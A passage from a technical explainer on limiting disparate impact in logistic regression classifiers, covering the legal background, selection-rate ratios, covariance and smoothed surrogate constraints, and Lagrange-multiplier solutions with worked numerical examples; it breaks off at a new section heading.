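# Disparate impact constraints in logistic regression: how they are imposed and what they cost in accuracy

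## Measuring disparate impact in a logistic classifier

A practice has a disparate impact when it applies the same rule to everybody but leaves one group worse off than another. The term comes from American employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both disadvantaged Black applicants. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that good intentions did not make the requirements lawful.

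Computer scientists later applied the term to classifiers, programs that learn from past cases to sort people into categories such as "interview" and "reject". A classifier can heavily favour one group even if nobody intended it to. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to limit the disparity during training and tried to measure how much this reduces accuracy. Much of this work uses logistic regression, which is simple enough that one can see where the disparity comes from.

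### From score to decision

Logistic regression describes each person by a list of numbers, called features: years of experience, say, or a test mark. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products, together with a constant. The result is the person's score:

s = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

A fixed formula then turns the score into a probability that the person belongs to the positive class, the one that gets the favourable decision:

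p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 gives a probability of one half, a score of 2 gives about 0.88, and a score of −2 gives about 0.12. The usual rule selects everyone whose probability is at least one half, which means a score of at least 0. The points where the score is 0 form the decision boundary.

Training chooses the weights that minimize the total log loss over the training data. Each person's log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to their true label. Someone with a positive label adds 0.13 to the total if their predicted probability is 0.88 and 2.12 if it is 0.12, so confident mistakes add much more to the total than confident correct predictions. The total has no term for group membership.

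### Selection rates, their ratio and their gap

The sensitive attribute is the group variable, such as sex or race, used to compare outcomes. A group's selection rate is the share of its members whom the classifier puts in the positive class. Its base rate is the share whose true label is positive. Because the base rate depends on the data, changing the classifier can change only the selection rate. Much of the argument about fairness concerns how the two rates are related.

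Suppose 700 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the classifier selects 210 men and 45 women. The selection rates are 30% and 15%. The disparate impact ratio, which is the lower rate divided by the higher one, is 0.5. The selection-rate gap, also called the demographic parity difference, is 15 percentage points.

*Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017) states the limit on the ratio as a p%-rule, which requires the ratio to be at least p/100. The example satisfies a 50%-rule and fails an 80%-rule. To satisfy the 80%-rule, the employer could select 72 women instead of 45, since 24% is four-fifths of 30%. It could also reject 79 of the 210 selected men and select no more women. If the number of places is fixed at 255, it could select 189 men and 66 women, which gives rates of 27% and 22% and a ratio of 0.81. These changes affect applicants very differently, but the ratio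 doesn't show which one the employer made.

The ratio and the gap can also rank disparities differently. Rates of 90% and 75% have the same 15-point gap as the example, but their ratio is 0.83, which passes the 80% rule. Rates of 2% and 1% have only a one-point gap, but their ratio is 0.5. The difference between the measures matters most when the classifier selects few people, because a few decisions can then change the ratio substantially.

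### Why deleting the attribute does not close the gap

The obvious remedy is to remove sex from the features. It usually fails, and the score formula shows why. The difference between the average score of men and the average score of women is a sum with one term per feature:

average score of men − average score of women = Σ wⱼ × (men's average of xⱼ − women's average of xⱼ)

Deleting sex from the classifier removes one term from the score, but every other feature on which men and women differ still contributes. If women in the data have on average three fewer years of unbroken employment than men, and each year has a weight of 0.2, that feature alone lowers their average score by 0.6 relative to men's. For a person on the decision boundary, a drop of 0.6 lowers the predicted probability from 0.50 to 0.35.

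Deleting sex can even make the remaining terms larger. Any feature that helps predict the label lowers the log loss, whatever the reason. If past managers marked women down, being a woman predicts a negative label, and without sex the model can recover part of that prediction by putting more weight on features that correlate with sex. Zafar and colleagues describe the result as indirect discrimination, in which past unfair treatment of a group persists in the predictions. Redlining deliberately relied on the same kind of correlation. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes, 2020) explains that a decision maker who wants to disadvantage a racial group can leave race out and use a correlated feature such as location.

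The average score is only a guide to the selection rate, which depends on how many people in each group score above zero. But it is convenient to control, and the covariance constraint that Zafar and colleagues propose limits it.

### Why using the attribute creates a different problem

The employer could instead put sex back into the decision rule, keeping the threshold at one half for men and lowering it for women until 45 more women pass. Both rates would then be 30%. But a man and a woman with the same features, each with a probability of 0.45, may now receive opposite decisions solely because of their sex. This is disparate treatment, because the decision changes when only the sensitive attribute changes.

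*Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2019), the longer journal version of their work, distinguishes disparate impact from disparate treatment using six invented pedestrians, three men and three women. Several classifiers decide which of them the police should stop on suspicion of carrying a weapon. One classifier ignores sex and uses only a bulge in the clothing and closeness to a crime scene. It stops all three men and two of the three women, so it has disparate impact but no disparate treatment. Another stops two men and two women, so it has no disparate impact. It does have disparate treatment, because it stops a man but not a woman when both have a bulge and are near a crime scene.

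To avoid explicit disparate treatment, Zafar and colleagues use the sensitive attribute, here sex, only in training. The constraint that limits the disparity requires each person's sex in the training data, but the finished classifier computes its score from the other features alone, so two people who match on those features always get the same decision. This may not settle the legal question. Zafar and colleagues note that the doctrine of disparate treatment also covers intentional discrimination through correlated features, and they address only the explicit kind.

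### The four-fifths guideline and its legal standing

The 80% figure comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted in 1978. Del Barrio and colleagues trace the idea to California's Fair Employment Practice Commission in 1971. Under section 4 of the guidelines (29 CFR 1607.4), federal enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for disparate impact. Under the same section, a smaller difference can count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on very few people.

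The 80% threshold is a rule of thumb for regulators and doesn't bind courts. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, as amended in 1991, contains no such number. At summary judgment or trial, a claim goes through three steps. The complaining party must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer may then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the complaining party can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

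A ratio of 0.5 helps the complaining party only with the first step, and even there they have to tie the disparity to the particular practice. The accuracy of a constrained classifier could matter in court at the last step. A classifier that selects more evenly and predicts just as well closely resembles the alternative the statute describes, but if it is three points less accurate, the defendant can argue that it is not equally effective.

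Federal agencies have been retreating from disparate-impact liability since April 2025, when President Trump ordered them to deprioritise its enforcement (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). The Justice Department cut back its rules for recipients of federal funds that December, and the Education Department rescinded its rule in July 2026 (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional (*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, 2026), and the EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*).

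The statute has not changed. The June opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, and private lawsuits and state-law claims remain available. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, disagrees with the Justice Department in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She regards existing civil rights law as one of the few tools for holding automated hiring systems to account until Congress passes new laws.

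The Office of Legal Counsel's reasoning also bears on the training-only solution. The Office mainly objects that fear of liability pushes employers into decisions based on race. It also argues that even a step that is neutral on its face is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. A constraint added during training to even out selection rates across races would seem to fit that description, although the finished classifier doesn't use anyone's race. Courts may not accept the argument, but an engineer can no longer assume that keeping race out of the final formula rules out disparate treatment.

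### When equal selection rates are the right aim

Zafar and colleagues argue in the 2019 paper that, apart from the law, whether equal selection rates are desirable depends on how reliable the labels are. The selection rate takes no account of whether any decision was correct. This is useful in recruiting or lending, where nobody may know which past decisions were correct and the labels may record the prejudices of the people who made them. Comparing error rates is of little use there, because an "error" would only be a disagreement with a biased manager.

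When labels are reliable, however, they can be used to separate disparities that reflect qualifications from those that do not. A rule that equalises selection rates regardless may turn away qualified people because of their group. For such cases, Zafar and colleagues recommend comparing error rates across groups, and they call unequal error rates disparate mistreatment. A common version of the criterion, equality of odds, requires the classifier to select the same share of truly positive people in every group, and the same share of truly negative people in every group.

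The job example can be filled in so that it satisfies equality of odds exactly.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 700 | 300 |
| Positive label (base rate) | 280 (40%) | 30 (10%) |
| Selected, among those with a positive label | 168 (60%) | 18 (60%) |
| Selected, among those with a negative label | 42 (10%) | 27 (10%) |
| Selected in all (selection rate) | 210 (30%) | 45 (15%) |

Qualified men and women have the same chance of selection, as do unqualified men and women, yet the disparate impact ratio is 0.5, entirely because the base rates differ. Del Barrio and colleagues show that under equality of odds, the selection-rate gap equals the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between the shares of qualified and unqualified people selected. Here that is (0.40 − 0.10) × (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.15. When base rates differ, a classifier can have both equal odds and equal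 selection rates only if it selects qualified and unqualified people equally often, which makes it useless. Equal odds also does not imply equal overall error rates. In the table, the classifier is wrong about 22% of the men and 13% of the women, because it errs more often on qualified people and a larger share of the men are qualified.

How to interpret the table depends on where the 10% came from. If it accurately measures who could do the job, closing the gap means passing over better-qualified men or hiring women who will struggle. If it records the judgments of a generation of biased managers, the 10% is itself a result of discrimination, and a classifier with perfectly equal odds will reproduce that discrimination.

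Del Barrio and colleagues instead recommend equal selection rates where bias has distorted the features, and equality of odds where bias has distorted the recorded decisions. The second recommendation is hard to accept as it stands, because equality of odds treats the recorded decisions as correct. They add that equality of odds suits cases where the truth about past decisions is available, and here they agree with Zafar and colleagues.

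Zafar and colleagues cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) as legal support for the worry about qualified candidates. New Haven's fire department had discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters outperformed the others. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the department lacked a strong basis in evidence to expect liability for disparate impact. The ruling did not generally ban equalizing selection rates, and it concerned people who had already taken the exam.

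In their 2017 paper, Zafar and colleagues assume that biased labels still carry some information about the true ones, because otherwise there would be nothing to learn. Equal selection rates change how many women are selected, but the classifier's ranking of them still comes largely from the suspect labels. Biased labels also affect estimates of how much the constraint reduces accuracy, because test accuracy is agreement with the test labels. If those labels are biased, some of the accuracy that a constrained classifier loses is agreement with the bias.

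## Turning a selection-rate limit into a trainable constraint

An employer who wants a disparate impact ratio of at least 0.8 cannot simply add that requirement to the training problem. At each step of fitting a logistic regression, software calculates the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. This works because the log loss, unlike the selection rate, changes smoothly with the weights.

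### Why the ratio cannot be trained directly

Suppose the classifier selects 45 of the 300 women, and the highest-scoring woman it rejects has a score of −0.02. A change in the weights that raises her score by 0.01 leaves her rejected, and the women's selection rate stays at 15%. The gradient of the rate is zero even though she is close to being selected. When her score reaches 0, the rate jumps by a third of a percentage point. The selection rate is therefore a step function of the weights, and so is the ratio of two selection rates.

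The ratio is also non-convex, the first reason Zafar and colleagues give for not constraining it directly. A set of classifiers is convex if averaging the weights of any two of them always gives another classifier in the set. Solvers need this property and a convex loss to guarantee that they have found the best solution overall, rather than one that is only better than those near it.

The set of linear classifiers with equal selection rates is not convex, because averaging the weights of two of them can produce a classifier with unequal rates. Suppose the two people in group A have features (3, −1) and (−1, 3), the two in group B have (1, −3) and (−3, 1), and a classifier selects anyone with a positive score. Scoring by the first feature alone selects one person from each group, and so does scoring by the second alone, so both classifiers have a selection-rate ratio of 1. Averaging their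 weights gives each feature a weight of one half. Both members of A then score 1 and both members of B score −1, so the averaged classifier selects everyone in A and no one in B, and the ratio is 0.

Researchers avoid both problems by using a surrogate. A group's selection rate is the average, over its members, of a step function that equals 1 when the score s is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. A surrogate replaces the step with a more manageable function φ(s).

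### The covariance constraint

The simplest choice is φ(s) = s, which replaces each group's selection rate with its average score. Zafar and colleagues arrive at it through the covariance between the sensitive attribute and the score. Let zᵢ be 1 if person i belongs to group A and 0 if they belong to group B, let z̄ be the average of the zᵢ, and let N be the number of people in the training data. Then

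Cov = (1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄) sᵢ

The textbook formula also subtracts the average score from each sᵢ, but this doesn't change the result because the deviations zᵢ − z̄ add up to zero.

Substituting the score formula and collecting the terms that belong to each weight gives

Cov = w₁k₁ + w₂k₂ + … + w_d k_d, where kⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄) xᵢⱼ

Each kⱼ is the covariance between one feature and the sensitive attribute. It depends only on the data, so it can be calculated once, before training. The constrained covariance is therefore a linear function of the weights, and the weights that keep it between −c and c form a convex region between two parallel planes.

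The full training problem, with yᵢ equal to 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one, is

minimize −Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

subject to −c ≤ (1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄) sᵢ ≤ c

Here c is the tolerance. Since the log loss is convex too, a standard solver can find the best solution. Zafar and colleagues note that this solution is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other weights give a lower loss without a larger covariance. The guarantee does not extend to accuracy or the disparate impact ratio, which are what the employer cares about.

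They also reverse the problem, minimizing the absolute covariance while keeping the loss to no more than (1 + γ) times that of the unconstrained classifier. With γ = 0.05, for example, this finds the smallest covariance achievable with at most a 5% increase in loss. Either side in a disparate impact case could use this version to look for the less discriminatory alternative at issue in the last step of the legal test. The loss limit can also be applied to each person separately, so that chosen individuals whom the unconstrained classifier selected are still selected.

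### What a covariance limit allows

A tolerance of 0.05 means little until someone translates it into a difference between groups. Let q be group A's share of the data, so that z̄ = q, and let m_A and m_B be the two groups' mean scores. Members of A have a deviation of 1 − q and members of B a deviation of −q. Group A has qN members, whose scores add up to qN·m_A, and the scores in group B add up to (1 − q)N·m_B. Therefore

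Cov = (1/N) [(1 − q)·qN·m_A − q·(1 − q)N·m_B] = q(1 − q)(m_A − m_B)

The covariance is the gap in mean scores multiplied by q(1 − q). If women are 30% of the applicants, q(1 − q) is 0.21, and a covariance limit of 0.05 allows a mean-score gap of 0.05/0.21, or about 0.24. In the earlier example, years of unbroken employment alone created a gap of 0.6, so the solver would have to cut that feature's weight from 0.2 to about 0.08 or offset it with a feature on which women do better.

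The same limit is much looser when one group is small. In the Bank Marketing data, a benchmark for predicting which bank clients will take out a term deposit, the smaller of two age groups has 1,978 of the 41,188 clients. This makes q(1 − q) about 0.046, so a covariance limit of 0.05 allows a gap of 1.09.

The covariance also depends on how the attribute is coded. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) codes it as 0 and 1, which gives the identity above. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) codes it as −1 and 1, which doubles the covariance. A tolerance copied between programs that use different codings can be twice or half as strict as intended.

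### Equal mean scores with unequal selection rates

Even a covariance of zero doesn't guarantee similar selection rates. Suppose the four members of group A have scores of 1, 1, 1 and −3, and the four members of group B have −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both groups have a mean score of 0, so the covariance is zero and the classifier satisfies the strictest possible constraint, but it selects 75% of group A and 25% of group B.

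Changing the intercept w₀ adds the same number to every score, so the two means stay equal and the covariance stays at zero. The selection rates, however, change a lot.

| Added to every score | Group A selected | Group B selected | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0% | 25% | 0 |
| 0 | 75% | 25% | 0.33 |
| +1.5 | 75% | 100% | 0.75 |
| +3.5 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

The favoured group switches from B to A and back to B as the intercept rises. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, prove that the intercept does not affect any linear surrogate of this kind. Such a surrogate is a weighted sum of scores whose weights add up to zero, so a constant added to every score cancels out. The formula for Cov in terms of the model weights likewise has no w₀ term.

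So the constraint does not directly affect the intercept. The solver sets the intercept as in ordinary logistic regression, at the value where the average predicted probability equals the share of positive labels in the training data. This condition does not include how many people from each group fall just above or just below the boundary.

The covariance also depends on the size of the weights, so halving every weight, including the intercept, halves the covariance without changing any decision. Zafar and colleagues describe the score as a signed distance to the boundary, but a true distance would be divided by the length of the weight vector, and their logistic constraint omits that division. The log loss discourages shrinking the weights, since smaller weights make correct predictions less confident, but some of the reduction in covariance can still come from shrinking, which does not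 help the rejected group.

People far from the boundary distort the mean too. Someone with a score of 10 counts as much as ten people with a score of 1, although all eleven get the same decision. Yao and colleagues found that such outliers made up 0.82% of the points in Bank Marketing, 7.61% in Adult, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and 5.12% in COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants and whether they reoffended. Nearly all were on the positive side. A solver can close the gap in means by raising the scores of a few women who were already selected.

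Flexible models have more room to do this. Lohaus and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,000 people from Adult, using a kernel that allows very irregular boundaries. Unless strong regularization kept the model simple, tightening the tolerance had no effect on the selection-rate gap. Simpler linear versions did reasonably well on Adult and on a Dutch dataset, but on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, neither kind reached a small gap. These models used a different loss from logistic regression but the same surrogate. A logistic regression with a few dozen features is at lower risk of this failure, but one with thousands of interaction terms may not be.

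The covariance can also be nonzero when selection rates are equal. With scores of 1 and −1 in group A and 5 and −1 in group B, both groups have a selection rate of 50%, but their mean scores differ by 2. Zafar and colleagues say that equal selection rates imply a covariance close to zero in a large sample. That is true if the whole distribution of scores is the same in both groups, but equal rates alone are not enough.

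### When the covariance is a good guide

If the two groups' score distributions differ only by a shift, equal means imply equal selection rates, whatever the intercept. Even then, the right tolerance depends on how many people the classifier selects. Suppose both groups' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5, and women are 30% of the applicants. If the classifier selects 30% of the men, the 80% rule requires it to select at least 24% of the women, which allows a mean-score gap of up to 0.27 and a covariance of up to about 0.057. If it selects only 3% of the men, it must select at least 2.4% of the women, and the covariance can be no more than about 0.030.

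Zafar and colleagues found that in the Adult and Bank Marketing training sets the ratio rose as they lowered the tolerance, reaching 1 when the covariance was zero. They say an exact mapping between covariance and ratio would be hard to derive because it depends on the classifier and the data. *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* (2026) still uses group means, penalizing differences in mean scores, and notes that equal means do not imply equal decision rates.

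There is also a recent result in the covariance's favour. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, study what happens when one adds λ times the covariance to the average log loss, with z = 1 for the favoured group. They suppose unlimited data and a score that can be any function of the features. The best predicted probability for someone with features x is then

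p(x) = η(x) − λ(a(x) − q)

where η(x) is the chance that such a person has a positive label and a(x) is the chance that they belong to the favoured group. The more someone's features suggest membership of the favoured group, the more their probability falls. Song and colleagues prove that selecting everyone for whom p(x) exceeds one half gives the same decisions as penalizing the real selection-rate gap directly, a property called Fisher consistency.

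The proof requires p(x) to lie between 0 and 1 for everyone, which limits λ. If q is 0.7 and some people have a 5% chance of a positive label and a 90% chance of belonging to the favoured group, λ must stay below 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. Above the limit, the training objective keeps improving as those people's scores fall, without end. In a simulation with a limit of 1.18, decisions stayed close to the best possible below the limit and got much worse above it. Song and colleagues had to bound the features because the limit would otherwise have been zero.

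The theorem does not conflict with the eight-person example, because it covers only the minimizer of a particular objective, while the example concerns any classifier that satisfies the constraint. But an ordinary logistic regression usually cannot produce the p(x) in the formula, because it can only add up weighted features. The theorem also does not give a limit on the gap for a given covariance tolerance.

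### Surrogates closer to the step

The obvious improvement is a φ that stops growing for people far from the boundary. Zafar and colleagues tried this in a separate 2017 paper on disparate mistreatment, using φ(s) = min(0, s). Everyone above the boundary counts as 0, but people below it still count according to their distance. The constraint becomes a difference of two concave functions, so the solver has to use a series of convex approximations and isn't guaranteed to find the best solution. In the eight-person example, the function averages −0.75 in both groups, so it also misses the gap between the 75% and 25% selection rates. Unlike the mean score, it does respond to the intercept.

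Wu, Zhang and Wu tried in 2019 to keep the problem convex by using two surrogates. They wrote the selection-rate gap as A's selection rate plus B's rejection rate minus 1. Replacing the step function with max(0, 1 + s) gives an upper bound on this gap, and replacing it with min(1, s) gives a lower bound. Keeping the upper bound below one limit and the lower bound above another should keep the true gap between those limits.

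Lohaus and colleagues found that the two constraints often have no solution in common. On their toy dataset, the problem was infeasible whenever the gap was limited to 1.13 or less in both directions. When they set one limit to zero, the other had to exceed 1.95. A selection-rate gap can never exceed 1, so limits this high do not restrict it. Part of the reason is that the upper bound is very loose. Even if both groups have identical scores, it is at least 1, because max(0, 1 + s) + max(0, 1 − s) is never less than 2. Lohaus and colleagues' own method, SearchFair, uses such bounds one at a time.

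A third option is the sigmoid, the formula that turns a score into a predicted probability. The constraint then limits the difference between the groups' average probabilities. Since the sigmoid stays between 0 and 1, no single outlier can dominate. But it rises slowly, so a score of 1 counts as 0.73 of a selection and a score of −1 as 0.27. In the eight-person example, the average probabilities are 0.56 and 0.44. Their ratio of 0.79 nearly passes the 80% rule, while the true ratio of selection rates is 0.33.

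The remedy is to multiply the score by a constant α before applying the sigmoid, which makes the rise steeper. Khatti and colleagues also propose an alternative they call the smoothed step. It starts from a ramp that is 0 for scores below −0.5, climbs in a straight line to 1 at a score of 0.5, and stays there. The ramp's slope is undefined at its two corners, so they write the ramp in terms of max(t, 0) and round the corners off by replacing max(t, 0) with ½(t + √(t² + μ)), where μ is a small positive number. The smoothed step can also be scaled by α.

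The table shows the gap between A and B for the eight people, as measured by each surrogate, before and after adding 1.5 to every score.

| Measure of the gap | Original scores | All scores + 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True selection-rate gap | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Mean score (covariance constraint) | 0 | 0 |
| min(0, s) | 0 | −0.38 |
| Wu, Zhang and Wu's bounds | −1 to 2 | −2.13 to 2 |
| Sigmoid | 0.12 | 0.02 |
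| Sigmoid with α = 10 | 0.50 | −0.24 |
| Ramp, before smoothing | 0.50 | −0.25 |

The example makes the ramp look more accurate than it is, because nobody's score is within 0.5 of the boundary. In real data, many people's scores are that close, so the ramp needs scaling too.

These surrogates are non-convex, so the solver may stop at a solution that is only locally best. As α grows, the surrogate also becomes flat over most of its range, like the step it approximates. At α = 50 the ramp climbs from 0 to 1 between scores of −0.01 and 0.01, and only people in or near that narrow band affect its gradient. Yao and colleagues warn that too large a scale makes training harder for this reason. Khatti and colleagues saw no such difficulty with their solver and generally got better results with larger values.

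In Yao and colleagues' own comparison on Adult, Bank Marketing and COMPAS, the scaled sigmoid left smaller selection-rate gaps than the three unbounded surrogates they tested, including the mean score, and its results varied less between runs. They also propose a correction for unbounded surrogates, which multiplies one group's surrogate by a factor chosen so that the surrogate gap equals the true gap, retrains, and updates the factor until it stops changing. The correction reduced the selection-rate gap for the unbounded surrogates but sometimes slightly increased it for the sigmoids.

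### How close the achieved ratio comes to the imposed one

Theorem 1 of Khatti and colleagues, adapted from Yao and colleagues, gives conditions under which a small surrogate gap guarantees a small true selection-rate gap. The surrogate φ must take values between 0 and 1, and φ − ½ must be symmetric about the origin. For some γ below one half, φ must be within γ of 0 or 1 for every person in the training data. If the surrogate gap is at most ε, the true gap is at most ε + γ, according to the theorem as printed.

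The printed bound is too tight. For example, suppose each group has one person, with φ equal to 0.6 for the first and 0.4 for the second. The surrogate gap is 0.2 and γ is 0.4, so the theorem bounds the selection-rate gap at 0.6. But the classifier selects the first person and rejects the second, so the actual gap is 1. The error arises because the proof rescales φ to run from −1 to 1 without doubling γ.

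Each person's φ differs from their actual decision, counted as 1 or 0, by at most γ, so each group's average φ differs from its selection rate by at most γ. If the average φ values of two groups differ by at most ε, their selection rates therefore differ by at most ε + 2γ. In the two-person example, this bound is exactly 1.

The condition on γ applies to everybody, so a single person on the boundary, with φ near one half, makes the bound useless. Yao and colleagues therefore allow some exceptions. Each exception adds at most half of one person's share of their group, so 50 exceptions in a group of 2,643 people would add less than one percentage point. The covariance constraint has no comparable bound, because the score can be any number.

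Khatti and colleagues compared imposed and achieved ratios on two datasets. For a target ratio δ, they required δ times each group's average φ to be no more than the other group's average, which avoids a division. They trained a model for each of a range of targets, then calculated the highest ratio that its actual decisions satisfied. Without scaling, the smoothed step almost reached the imposed ratio and the sigmoid fell far short. With α = 50, both matched it closely.

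On the Law School data, where the label is passing the bar exam and the sensitive attribute is race, the constraint had no effect until the target reached about 0.7 to 0.8. On Adult, it had no effect until about 0.3 to 0.4. These values are close to the ratios in the labels, 0.78 for Law School and 0.36 for Adult. At a target of 0.9, where the constraint was active on both datasets, the surrogate and the real decisions agreed to two decimal places.

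Only the Law School model was linear with a sigmoid output, in effect a logistic regression. The Adult model was a neural network with two hidden layers. The published curves come from the training data, although Khatti and colleagues report similar results on test data. The better surrogate, the smoothed step, added little computing time for the Law School model, where a run took 11.5 minutes compared with 10.9 for the covariance. On Adult, a run took 380 minutes with the smoothed step and 149 with the covariance.

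### Choosing a surrogate and setting the tolerance

For logistic regression, the covariance constraint is still the sensible first attempt. It is convex, standard solvers can handle it, and different people running it on the same data will get the same answer. Its tolerance is better treated as a setting to adjust than as a limit on the selection-rate gap.

Zafar and colleagues set the covariance limit as a fraction of the unconstrained classifier's covariance, which avoids the differences in group size and coding described above. An engineer can train at fractions of 1, 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0, count the people selected from each group in a held-out validation set, and take the largest fraction that meets the target ratio. Training at every fraction is worthwhile because the ratio may not rise steadily as the covariance falls.

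If the ratio is still below target at a covariance of zero, the next choice is a scaled sigmoid or smoothed step, with the target ratio written directly into the constraint. The covariance solution is a reasonable starting point. Raising α in stages should help with vanishing gradients, and running the solver from a few other starting points will show whether it is settling on poor local solutions. Setting the target slightly above the legal or policy figure, say 0.85 for an 80% rule, allows for differences between the training data and new applicants.

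All these counts have to use the cut-off that will apply in practice. An employer with 255 places will take the 255 highest scores, and the lowest of them may be well above or below 0. Changing the cut-off changes the ratio but not the covariance, as the table of shifted scores shows. With a scaled surrogate, the employer should subtract the expected cut-off from the score so that φ is steepest around the cut-off.

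After training, the employer should count the actual decisions again on data not used for training or for choosing the tolerance, and check both selection rates as well as their ratio. A classifier that selects everyone has a ratio of 1. On Bank Marketing, Zafar and colleagues found that their constrained classifiers raised the ratio only by rejecting more clients from the favoured group.

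## Solving the constrained problem with Lagrange multipliers

A general-purpose solver can minimize the log loss under a covariance limit directly. Ordinary logistic regression software can't, because it accepts only features, labels and a weight for each person. The method of Lagrange multipliers moves the limit into the objective as a penalty, so that every step is an unconstrained fit. It also extends, with some complications, to limits on scaled surrogates and on the selection rates themselves.

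### The multiplier as a price

Let ℓ(w) be the average log loss and v(w) the violation, meaning the amount by which a quantity exceeds its limit. For the upper covariance limit, v = Cov − c. The Lagrangian adds the two, with a multiplier λ on the violation:

ℓ(w) + λ·v(w)

For a convex loss and a linear limit, the weights w solve the constrained problem exactly when some λ satisfies four conditions:

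1. The gradient of the Lagrangian with respect to w is zero.
2. The limit holds, so v(w) ≤ 0.
3. The multiplier is not negative, so λ ≥ 0.
4. Either the multiplier or the violation is zero, so λ·v(w) = 0.

The fourth condition means that a limit the covariance hasn't reached has a multiplier of zero. The lower covariance limit, −c, has its own multiplier. Unless c is 0, the covariance can't be at both limits, so at most one of the two multipliers is positive.

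For the covariance constraint, the first condition has a simple form. The gradient of the average log loss with respect to wⱼ is (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢⱼ, and the gradient of the covariance is kⱼ. Adding λ times the second to the first and setting the sum to zero gives, for every feature j,

Σᵢ [pᵢ − (yᵢ − λ(zᵢ − z̄))] xᵢⱼ = 0

An ordinary logistic regression satisfies the same equation with yᵢ alone in the inner bracket. The multiplier therefore shifts the labels. Suppose 70% of the applicants are men, men have z = 1, and λ is 0.1. Every man's label falls by 0.03 and every woman's rises by 0.07, so the model fits a target of 0.97 for a man with a positive label and 1.07 for a woman with one. Song and colleagues' formula for unlimited data makes the same adjustment.

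At the solution, λ is also the rate at which the loss falls as the tolerance increases. If λ is 0.1, tightening the covariance limit from 0.05 to 0.04 raises the average log loss by about 0.001. A change in log loss doesn't convert into a change in accuracy at any fixed rate.

### A worked example with two coefficients

Near its minimum, the log loss is close to a quadratic function, and with a quadratic one can do the whole calculation by hand. Suppose the unconstrained fit gives the weights w* = (1, 1), and moving away from them adds a loss of

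½ [4(w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)²]

The curvatures are 4 and 1, so moving w₁ away from w* raises the loss four times as much as moving w₂ the same distance. The constraint is 3w₁ + 4w₂ ≤ 2, where 3 and 4 stand for the feature covariances k₁ and k₂. At w* the left side is 7, which exceeds the limit by 5.

Setting the derivatives of the Lagrangian to zero gives 4(w₁ − 1) + 3λ = 0 and (w₂ − 1) + 4λ = 0, and therefore

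w₁ = 1 − 0.75λ and w₂ = 1 − 4λ

Substituting these into the constraint gives 3w₁ + 4w₂ = 7 − 18.25λ, which equals 2 when λ = 5/18.25 = 0.274. The solution is w = (0.795, −0.096), with an extra loss of 0.685.

The second weight drops by 1.10 and the first by only 0.21, because the two features contribute about equally to the disparity but the loss is much less sensitive to the second weight. As a check on the multiplier, raising the limit from 2 to 2.1 reduces the extra loss from 0.685 to 0.658, a drop of 0.027, or 0.274 times the increase in the limit. The multiplier rises as the limit tightens. At a limit of 6 it is only 0.055, because the first reductions in disparity add the least loss.

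### Starting from a loss budget

In Zafar and colleagues' reversed problem, the engineer fixes the loss budget and minimizes the covariance, so the multiplier, μ, now multiplies the loss. Dividing the new Lagrangian by μ gives the old one with λ = 1/μ, so the two problems have the same set of solutions. In the example, a budget of 0.685 gives (0.795, −0.096) again. Half that budget lowers 3w₁ + 4w₂ from 7 to 3.46, which is 71% of the reduction achieved with the full budget.

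Zafar and colleagues write that a budget of γ = 0 gives the most fairness possible with no loss in accuracy. For logistic regression, this setting has no effect. The log loss is strictly convex in the scores, so only one set of training scores minimizes it. Those scores determine the covariance, so the covariance cannot change unless the loss increases.

Zafar and colleagues introduced the reversed problem partly because the constrained classifiers on Bank Marketing only rejected more clients from the favoured group, which a bank that wants new subscribers may not accept. With a single budget for everyone, the classifiers on Adult and Bank Marketing still rejected some of the favoured group while selecting more of the other group. They then used the per-person limits to protect every favoured-group member whom the original classifier had selected. The resulting classifiers selected more people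 from both groups but were less accurate at the same disparate impact ratio, because they could raise the ratio only by selecting more people, many of whom have negative labels.

### When a fixed penalty is as good as a constraint

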